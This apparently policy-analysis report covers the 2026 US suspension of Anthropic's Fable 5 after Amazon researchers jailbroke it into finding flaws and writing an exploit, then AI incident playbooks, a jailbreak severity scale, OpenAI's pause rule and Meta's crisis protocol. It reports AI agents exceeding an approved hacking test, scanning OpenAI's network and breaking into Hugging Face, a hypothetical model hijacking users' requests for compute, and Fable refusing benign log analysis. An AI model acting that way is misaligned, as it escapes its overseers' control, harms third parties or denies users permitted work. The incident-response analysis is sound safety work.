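Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave their report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She wrote in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws themselves. They also needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing repairs to the flaws.

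It is unclear why Amazon tested the model. A Politico source cited in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon took its findings to Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with officials about frontier models in general.

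Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 pm, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat" that it did not explain. The models remained available until the order came that evening.

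The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to act first. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the government imposed the controls "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused its request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had mentioned a national security threat before the 90-minute demand.

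Both accounts could be true if officials asked for a withdrawal in the morning but didn't call it a matter of national security until 1 pm. But Anthropic probably knew what the complaint was about. An unnamed source told Fortune that the company's choice of Moussouris to review Amazon's findings may have helped provoke the order, because the administration regarded her as a political opponent (Kahn, 2026). If so, Anthropic already had those findings when the order arrived.

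On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives used *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) to ask when officials had first raised concerns, whether they had asked Anthropic to pause or repair the model, and what it would take to get the restriction lifted.

### How an export order shut out Americans too

The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad, or to any "foreign person" wherever they were. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those employed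 by Anthropic, because US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

A geoblock would not have been enough, because a person's location does not establish their nationality. Blocking every country except the United States would still have left access open to a French engineer in Chicago, whom the order also covered. Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It could have asked users to declare their citizenship, but few companies would rely on unchecked answers when a mistake might be a crime.

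Limiting Fable to American business customers would also have been difficult. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company that had built such a model into its own tools might have to stop foreign employees and contractors from using it even indirectly. An American bank, for example, would need to find every internal program that sent requests to Fable and work out who used each one. Some customers could probably have done this in a few weeks, but not in one evening.

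Anthropic could precisely control the activity that worried the government. It could have tightened the cybersecurity classifier that night, or sent every request involving code to Opus 4.8. Neither step would have satisfied the order, because it applied to the models themselves and not to particular outputs, as an essay in the Harvard Law Review points out. The government had restricted access partly by nationality, which Anthropic could not check. It could have restricted requests by subject instead, as Anthropic was already doing.

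The government's second letter, on 26 June, was much easier to follow. Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

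Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. Anthropic had only ever given it to organisations it knew, so the company could restore access for some of them and not others. Anthropic had no comparable list of known customers for Fable, which it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued that a ban on all foreign access was hard to justify unless Anthropic's safeguards were failing (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards were failing.

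Sacks described the jailbreak as a way through the barrier between a consumer product and Mythos's hacking abilities, and thought it absurd to call that minor. He accused Anthropic of putting its product ahead of safety after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that there would have been no order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

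In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. When pressed on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

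The media also reported a more alarming reason. Citing Semafor, Nolan wrote that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish what evidence there was. Tom's Hardware, drawing on the same reporting, wrote that such a group might have gained access to Mythos. Either would be a stronger reason to act quickly than anything in Amazon's report. Anthropic told Semafor that officials had not raised Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the jailbreak.

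Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company argued that if such a finding were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything. In a comparison it published later, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that all eight models it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

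This is good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable that an attacker could not get elsewhere, but it does not show how much further someone could have gone with the same method. Flaws that are public or were planted for a test may be so easy to find that a moderately good model does as well as a very strong one. A better test would use the method on code with flaws that only top experts can find, and compare Fable's results with those of weaker models.

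The exploit code also doesn't quite fit Anthropic's description of what Amazon obtained as routine defensive work inside the safety margin. Finding flaws that other models can find does belong there, but Anthropic's list puts writing exploits one level higher, among the requests that Fable should always block. Anthropic would presumably answer that an exploit any small model can write has little value.

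Moussouris largely agreed with Anthropic. She wrote that defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and that Amazon's prompts worked because they were requests for this kind of help. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter calling for the government to lift the controls, which about 100 security professionals signed. The signatories accepted that the Mythos models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but said the models were "not uniquely good" at it.

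Neither Moussouris nor the letter provides fully independent evidence about the report. Anthropic chose Moussouris, although she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and had some reason to avoid embarrassing herself there. She says the colleagues who signed the letter had not read the report. Their views are more useful on what other models could already do.

The best argument for the government is that Fable's safeguards were all that kept users from the full abilities of Mythos. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the level set by Mythos. On this view, it matters little that GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable to do. A complete jailbreak of Fable would give an attacker Mythos, a more serious threat than a jailbroken GPT-5.5, so even a small flaw in Fable's safeguards deserves more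 attention. An export lawyer similarly argued in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that if officials think foreigners may be able to unlock such abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later.

That would justify a short pause while experts examined the report. It is a weaker reason to keep Fable offline for more than two weeks, since nobody had publicly shown a complete jailbreak. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, CAISI's view is hard to reconcile with the claim that the original safeguards were weak enough to require a worldwide restriction.

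On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about this jailbreak. The government had a better point about who should decide. Anthropic was judging a flaw in its own product three days after launch, with a lot of money at stake, and outsiders had no good reason to take its word.

### The terms of return

To restore access to Fable, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use Amazon's technique. The classifier also produces more false positives, which Anthropic said it would work to reduce. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8. CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls.

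Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was wrong that nobody could fix it if a fix only has to stop that technique, but the extra false positives suggest she was right that the attempt would make the model worse for defenders.

The new classifier probably didn't make anyone much safer. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8, which now receives the blocked requests, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. Unless Opus's own safeguards stop them, users who try the technique on Fable may get much the same help from the weaker model. The classifier's main effect may have been to let the government point to a fix.

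The other terms concern future models. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic promised to:

- give government evaluators earlier access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic's own staff to help them;
- tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research;
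- work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Early government access to models is useful, but it didn't prevent the dispute in June. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials knew the release date and did not object. Officials and the company had not agreed beforehand on how severe a jailbreak must be before a model is withdrawn. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for this purpose with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

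Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. The emergency was over, but Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. It said, however, that the classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. The current version is Fable 5.2.

### What the withdrawal cost

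Fable 5 was offline for about 18 days. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers could fall back on Opus 4.8. Fable had been out for only three days, so few are likely to have depended on it yet, but customers who had already moved a product to Fable had to change it. One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued the government to overturn the order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

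Subscribers also lost most of a free trial. Anthropic had planned to include Fable in its paid plans at no extra cost from 9 to 22 June, but the model was offline for the last ten of those 14 days. When Fable returned, Anthropic included it until 7 July, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly allowance. It extended the offer to 12 July after complaints, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer for its return than those who bought it directly from Anthropic.

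Outside the United States, the withdrawal raised concerns about depending on AI controlled from abroad. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable before it went offline. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Neither pointed to a specific injury or loss, but a hospital choosing an AI supplier now has to consider that a foreign government could cut off its access in an evening. This may turn out to do more harm than the 18-day withdrawal itself.

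The cyber defenders in Project Glasswing probably lost the most. They had no equal substitute for Mythos 5, and even the approved American organisations went without it for two weeks. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for the programme's other partners, including all the international ones. Axios wrote that the loss had "stunted" the cyber capabilities of US allies, but it did not identify any attack that succeeded as a result, and it would be hard to prove that the loss caused one.

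Some of the harm to defenders without access to Mythos continued after July. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that Fable now handed ordinary defensive work to a weaker model, and that most of the organisations that needed help would never qualify for Mythos. Fable soon refused to analyse the logs from Hugging Face's July break-in, even though Anthropic counts analysing logs and responding to break-ins as benign work that its classifiers should allow.

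## What do response playbooks contain, and what triggers a restriction?

A response playbook is a plan, written before an incident, that lists the signs that should trigger a response, the measures staff may use and the people they must tell. Officials and Anthropic argued over Fable 5 partly because they had never agreed what kind of jailbreak would justify withdrawing a model.

### The four stages of a response

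O'Brien and colleagues set out one of the fullest public response plans for an AI company. The plan has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. They adapted it from a 2012 guide to computer security incidents by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The company does much of the work before an incident. It works out how people could use its model to cause catastrophic harm, sets a threshold for each kind of harm and decides what staff will do if someone crosses it. It also chooses a response team and trains it, including for problems nobody has predicted, and arranges fallback systems with customers for whom an outage would be dangerous.

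In the paper's biological weapons example, the company acts if it has evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that requires the same skills to design. It calls an emergency meeting and limits the model to safety-critical customers, while everyone else gets the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. The second trigger is more useful because waiting until someone has designed a real pathogen would be too late.

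During monitoring, the company keeps testing the released model, watches users' requests and the model's replies, and collects reports from users, outside researchers and the press. Staff then decide whether each alert is a real incident, a false alarm or a "benign positive", an accurate alert about approved activity. OpenAI's on-call staff seem to have treated the alert of 27 June 2026 as a benign positive, although the approved test did not include scanning the company's network.

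Staff learn to ignore alerts when there are too many false alarms, and an automatic restriction with a low threshold will interrupt customers unnecessarily. O'Brien and colleagues suggest matching the threshold to the response, so that weak evidence is enough to filter some outputs but a shutdown requires much stronger evidence.

Execution begins once staff have confirmed a serious incident. They alert government agencies and other companies, judge how severe the incident is and move critical customers to their fallback systems. They also contain the harm and then remove its cause. If someone is designing a pathogen, disabling the account may contain the harm. Changing the model so that it cannot help the next person takes longer, because the company has to check that the change works and has not caused new faults. Most emergency interventions only contain the harm, so they can be quick.

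In recovery, the company decides whether the model is safe to restore, tells customers what happened and considers refunds. It also investigates what caused the incident and why its preparation missed it. Some contracts promise customers a minimum amount of uptime, which can pressure the company to bring back a dangerous model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that these contracts include an exception for emergencies.

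The paper includes a hypothetical incident that runs through the stages in one night. At 1 am a model starts hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power for a task. About 15% of its answers no longer match the questions, rising to 30% an hour later. The company has set the service to shut down automatically for everyone except a list of essential customers if users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. This happens, and by 5 am staff have concluded that there has been a hack. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader follows the playbook and shuts the model down completely.

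A company can easily set a threshold too high, as in this story. Only about a tenth of the bad answers reach a person who could mark them, because the rest go straight to other software. So when 15% of answers are bad, users can mark at most 1.5% of all answers, half the 3% limit. Even if 30% are bad, and leaving aside ordinary complaints, the marks reach the limit only if everyone who sees a bad answer marks it.

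NIST replaced its 2012 incident response guide in April 2025. The new edition drops the four-stage cycle as its main structure and organizes incident response around the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. This makes preparing for incidents part of a company's year-round risk management, but the guide is not specific to AI. Later that year, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published a framework that applies NIST's approach to attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data. Customer misuse of a working model is a somewhat different problem, because nothing has broken and ordinary security software may have nothing to detect.

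### What companies have promised

Many AI companies publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades 12 of these documents against 65 criteria. One criterion is whether the framework describes in detail what the company will do in an incident, including how it will reduce harm and share information.

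| Score for incident procedures | Companies |
|---|---|
| 75% | Nvidia |
| 50% | Anthropic, G42, xAI |
| 25% | Amazon, Magic, OpenAI |
| 10% | Meta |
| 0% | Cohere, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Naver |

Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but only four scored that high for explaining how they would handle incidents. On paper, at least, companies have given more thought to release decisions than to incident response.

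Nvidia earned its high score by promising regular safety drills, describing how it could withdraw a model or return to an earlier version, and planning to warn other developers of severe hazards. However, it cannot withdraw the many models it releases for anyone to download.

In its framework, Anthropic wrote "we will develop internal safety procedures" for several scenarios, including severe jailbreaks. It mentioned restricting access, but only in "safety emergencies that cannot otherwise be mitigated". Stelling and colleagues marked the framework down because it promised future procedures without describing them and did not mention telling anyone outside the company during an incident.

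xAI gave more detail but hedged every step. It "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it decides that leaving the system on would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the chance of a catastrophe. It is hard to see how an outsider could ever show that xAI had broken this promise.

The grades measure companies' documents, which can differ a great deal from their conduct. xAI tied for second place, yet its restrictions on Grok's undressing edits were slow and incomplete. Its framework was little help because it covers catastrophes, and sexual images of strangers do not meet that threshold. Google DeepMind scored zero, but Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024 after problems with its output (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

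At least one of the graded frameworks has since changed. Stelling and colleagues graded the second version of Anthropic's policy, which committed the company to pause training if its security fell short, and to replace a released model with a weaker one if it could not make the model safe enough. According to Zhang and colleagues, the February 2026 version dropped the commitment to pause development when safety measures are inadequate. Anthropic cited collective action problems, which roughly means that a company that stops alone may achieve little while its rivals carry on. The policy director of METR, an outside evaluation group, worried that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually without anyone reacting.

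That worry seems justified for emergencies too. A fixed threshold is useful mainly because it lets staff act without first having to win an argument. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for its most severe internal alerts is much easier to follow and check than most of what is in the frameworks.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes response practices as still "fragmented and sometimes improvised". The paper drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked incident playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among possible security projects but did not place them in the top ten for importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could gain from some of the recommendations. Still, OpenAI's handling of its early warnings in summer 2026 fits the paper's description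 of response practices well.

Gekker and colleagues want separate playbooks for AI developers, for businesses that build on their models and for regulators. A developer's playbook would say when to revoke access, stop customers from retraining a model, return to an earlier saved version or limit what agents can do. A business's playbook would cover different decisions, such as whether to turn off its own product. The customers who lost Fable 5 in a single evening would have needed this second kind of playbook.

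### China's scheme and other official rules

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 TC260, a national standards committee, issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of what users send to a model and what it returns.

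The guidelines use the four stages that Chinese law already sets out for other emergencies: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. These are close to the stages in O'Brien and colleagues' plan. The guidelines also add industry-wide severity levels, which are more useful because two companies with the same problem could then rate it the same way. But the guidelines are advisory, and Zhang and colleagues think Chinese rules still focus more on harmful content and ordinary security problems than on preventing catastrophes.

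Western rules mostly set deadlines for companies to report incidents. California gives large developers 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027. The European Union's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. A company that waited for officials' advice before acting could be delayed by a day or more, which would have been far too long after the Christchurch attack.

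### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four scores:

| What the scale measures | Low score | High score |
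|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | The model produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The same technique works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes skill and effort | The model does most of the work |
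| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | The technique is already public, or easy to find |

The four scores add up to a provisional level. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how broad or well known it is.

People can raise the provisional level but cannot lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if an attacker could combine it with another weakness. This is a sensible rule for a company under commercial pressure, because a manager who dislikes the result cannot overrule it. The rule still depends on sound scoring, since the manager could argue for lower scores before the level is set.

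Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led an AI model to find the flaw that month would have been serious, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it then. A jailbreak that leads a model to find the same flaw today is rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the jailbreak adds no capability. A rating therefore goes out of date, and a restriction can stop being worthwhile without anyone having repaired the model.

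Under these rules, the exploit code that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 would probably rate CJS-0, because Anthropic found that weaker models could write it too. That rating may well be correct, but Anthropic made the same argument when it was trying to get the government's order lifted. The scale mostly measures what a technique has been shown to do. It would reflect officials' worry about what else a jailbreak might unlock only if raters chose to raise the level.

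Comparison with other tools is the right way to decide whether a restriction would prevent harm, since blocking something that attackers can easily get elsewhere achieves little. But it also makes a jailbreak count as less severe whenever a competitor releases a strong model with weak safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found similar reasoning in several safety frameworks and warned that it could lower standards across the industry.

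It also matters who does the rating. Anthropic and the large companies developing the scale with it know more than anyone else about jailbreaks, so it would be foolish to leave them out. But they have their own AI models and would each prefer low ratings for them, and capability gain is partly a matter of opinion. Because discoverability counts toward the score, a company may also be tempted to keep a report secret. Secrecy reduces the danger for a while, but it also stops outsiders from checking the rating. The scale would be more convincing if an independent body scored the serious cases.

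### Acting now or waiting for proof

A severity rating does not tell an operator how fast the abuse is growing or what a restriction would cost. Suppose that an operator hears that people are using its model to break into companies' computers. It needs 12 hours to check the report, which it thinks has a 20% chance of being true. If the report is true, the attacks are doing $10,000 of damage an hour at the start. A restriction would stop them but would cost $20,000 an hour in lost sales and disrupted work, whether or not the report is true. (All of these numbers are invented.)

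| How fast the damage grows | Damage in 12 hours if the report is true | Expected damage from waiting | Cost of restricting for 12 hours | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | $120,000 | $24,000 | $240,000 | Wait |
| It doubles every 6 hours | $260,000 | $52,000 | $240,000 | Wait |
| It doubles every 3 hours | $649,000 | $130,000 | $240,000 | Wait |
| It doubles every 2 hours | $1,818,000 | $364,000 | $240,000 | Restrict now |

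If abuse doubles every T hours, the expected damage from waiting w hours before restricting is p × h × (T ÷ 0.693) × (2^(w/T) − 1), where p is the probability that the report is true and h is the damage per hour at the start. The operator should restrict at once if this is higher than the cost of restricting for those w hours.

A small change in the doubling time, from three hours to two, reverses the decision, and an operator in the first hour of an incident can only guess at the doubling time. Checking faster makes the guess matter less. If the check took four hours, the expected damage from waiting with two-hour doubling would be about $17,000, compared with $80,000 for the restriction, and waiting would be better again.

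It can also look for a cheaper restriction. Suppose that throttling the model costs $5,000 an hour and prevents 70% of the damage. With three-hour doubling, throttling for 12 hours would prevent about $91,000 of expected damage at a cost of $60,000, so it would be worth doing even though the full restriction was not. This is a good reason to start with a mild measure while staff investigate, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest.

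This calculation is much too simple for some incidents. Abuse does not double forever, because attackers run out of targets or other people notice. A restriction may also drive away customers permanently. And if the possible harm is a pandemic, the damage would be so large and so hard to reverse that even a very small probability can justify a restriction, although people will disagree about how small.

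Other restrictions cost very little. If pausing an internal test costs $1,000 an hour and the possible damage is $10,000 an hour, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of trouble is above 10%, even if the damage is not growing. OpenAI's staff did not need to be confident that something was wrong to have a good reason to stop the run on 27 June.

An operator may also calculate honestly and still make the wrong decision, because most of the damage falls on other people. Suppose it counts the full cost of the restriction but only a tenth of the damage, the share it bears through lawsuits and bad publicity. Even with two-hour doubling, it then counts about $36,000 in expected damage, so it will wait.

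## Who may order a restriction?

Decision rights are the rules on who may impose, extend or lift a restriction. An operator that bears only a tenth of the damage may wait too long, even when one of its employees can see that it should act. It therefore matters whether that employee can impose a restriction without permission, and whether anyone outside the company can force it to act.

### Inside companies

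Some companies leave these decisions to their most senior executives. Facebook's staff, for example, needed Mark Zuckerberg's approval to change the news ranking after the 2020 election. This is reasonable because someone senior should be accountable for a change to what billions of people read. But a chief executive is often asleep or travelling, and if abuse doubles every two hours, an eight-hour wait for approval lets it grow sixteenfold. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical overnight incident, the team leader could shut the model down only because the playbook had already given them the authority.

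Giving authority to the staff on call removes that delay, but it does not make them willing to use it. Most alerts are false, so an engineer who lets a suspicious test continue will usually turn out to be right, while one who stops a harmless test has visibly wasted time and money. OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious test continue on 27 June 2026 and were wrong. On-call staff also need a rule about what to do when they are unsure.

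### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI introduced such a rule that August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that checks a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, then passes anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, day or night. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

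The rule changes what happens when staff can't tell. Suppose that OpenAI gets 100 of these alerts, of which ten are real. In half an hour, staff correctly dismiss 60 of the 90 false alarms and remain unsure about the other 30. They recognise four of the real incidents, wrongly dismiss one and remain unsure about five. (These numbers are invented.)

| What staff do when unsure | Real incidents left running | Harmless activities paused |
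|---|---|---|
| Let the activity continue | 6 | 0 |
| Pause it | 1 | 30 |

Pausing stops five more real incidents but causes 30 needless interruptions, or six for each additional incident stopped. The rule applies to OpenAI's own training and testing, where stopping an incident is worth that many interruptions.

Neither default helps when staff wrongly dismiss an incident. Under the new rule, the responders of 27 June might still have called their alert a false positive, since it came from an approved hacking test. The rule will work only if "false" means that the agents stayed within what they were allowed to do, not merely that someone can explain the hacking.

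The events of 19 July show another limit, which is that staff can't pause a test until they know which one to pause. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, so under the new rule staff would have had until 12:33 to decide. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents did not steal the credentials that opened the company's stored secrets until 14:43. A pause at 12:33 would have prevented that, but OpenAI connected the alert to the hacking test only later. The company is therefore building tools to halt all tests or all agents of a given type across its systems. Staff could then halt more than necessary at first and narrow the pause afterwards.

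OpenAI is also working on automatically terminating tests when nobody answers the page, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems. For models that work on long tasks, it has already built a more limited control, a monitor that can pause a session by itself and alert the user to examine what happened.

The reforms are less complete on restarts. OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but its technical report still listed both questions as unsettled, along with who may isolate systems and who tells the victims. Restart decisions matter as much as stop decisions because the agents broke into Hugging Face after the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. It would make sense to let any responder stop a run alone but require approval from someone outside the project to restart it.

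Larger decisions at OpenAI go through a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders, which makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety and security. These bodies cannot be expected to meet within half an hour, but they can settle some questions in advance. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had already committed, in its safety framework, to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. In August the company concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that level. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly for this reason and partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. The commitment left executives less room to argue about whether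 to pause, though OpenAI still decides whether a model has reached the Critical level.

### Meta's Crisis Policy Protocol

Meta has a more formal emergency procedure for Facebook and Instagram. It announced the Crisis Policy Protocol in August 2022, after a recommendation from the Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its decisions about posts. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its wider recommendations. Meta's *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2023) explains that the protocol is meant to balance speed, consistency and flexibility when there is a risk of imminent harm, but it does not give the criteria for activation or identify who decides. In high-risk events, Meta may limit features, slow messaging or reduce the spread of some content.

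The protocol was severely tested in Britain in 2024. On 29 July, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport. False claims that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online within hours, and riots followed in many towns.

| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July | The Southport attack |
| 30 July | Police dispute the online rumours at noon; the riots begin |
| 31 July | A Facebook user calls for people to smash mosques and burn buildings where migrants live; another shares an image of Muslim men chasing a toddler |
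| 4 August | A user shares an image of a giant man chasing Muslims, with a time and place to gather |
| 6 August | Meta designates the whole UK a temporary high-risk location |
| 7 August | The riots end |
| 20 August | The designation ends |

The designation came a week after the first riot and a day before the last. Under it, Meta removed calls to bring weapons to any place in the UK or to force entry to high-risk locations. Meta also set up a working group, which was smaller than the operations centre it sometimes opens to bring teams together in a crisis but did not open this time.

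In *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (April 2025), the Oversight Board ruled that Meta should have removed all three posts and that its crisis measures came "too late". Meta had a list of conditions under which it might, but did not have to, activate its crisis protocol. The Board recommended that Meta identify core criteria that would be enough to activate the protocol immediately, then keep checking whether the measures were still appropriate.

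The Board is right that a week was too long, but activating the protocol earlier might not have removed these posts. Users had reported all three, but Meta's automated systems left them up, and no human reviewed them until the Board took the cases. Meta's staff then removed the call to smash mosques but still thought the two images were allowed, so the problem with the images was how Meta read its rules. The Board also recommended that in-house experts review likely incitement during a crisis and guide the regular moderators, which would probably have helped more. Activating the protocol early would have been a good way to bring those experts in.

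Meta replied on 20 June 2025. In *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024), Meta wrote that it was "assessing feasibility" of the automatic criteria and wanted to balance quick responses with "principled framework activation", but it did not promise to adopt the criteria. It also described a separate internal system, updated in the summer of 2024, that tracks signals such as a rise in user reports and gaps in normal enforcement. Meta said it had since used this system during protests in Turkey and the conflict between India and Pakistan over Kashmir.

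Meta reasonably worries about automatic triggers, because a badly chosen one could restrict political speech across a whole country after every shocking crime. But it could choose a trigger that first brings in more human reviewers and lets a person decide whether to restrict speech. If that trigger fired by mistake, it would mostly waste the reviewers' time.

### What can governments order?

In an emergency, governments can order a restriction, ask for one, or require the company to tell them what has happened. The table shows the status of the main examples in early December 2026.

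| Power | Kind | What it allows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, crisis mechanism | Order | The Commission can make very large platforms reduce their part in a crisis | In force; apparently never used |
| EU AI Act | Order, though the law calls it a request | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU data protection law | Order | A national authority can ban a company from processing personal data | In force; Italy used it against ChatGPT in 2023 |
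| US export controls | Order | The Commerce Department can require a licence to give foreigners access | In force; controls on Fable 5 lifted on 30 June |
| White House Accord | Voluntary commitment | Companies promise safety teams and outside audits | First deadline on 31 December |
| NSA request on cryptography | Request | Companies pause research | Reportedly in effect; stricter rules under discussion |
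| California's SB 53 | Duty to report | Officials learn of critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Duty to report | Officials learn of safety incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU's Digital Services Act has a crisis mechanism for extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A board of national regulators must first recommend action. The European Commission can then require a company to assess whether its service is contributing to the threat, take measures to address any contribution, and report back. The company chooses the measures, which can last three months and be extended once by up to three more. The Commission must publish its decision.

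These are good protections against abuse, but they make the mechanism slow. A recommendation, a decision and a company's own assessment would take too long for a video that people are uploading every second, so the mechanism is better suited to a pandemic or a war. It also doesn't cover an AI model unless the model is part of a platform or search engine large enough to qualify.

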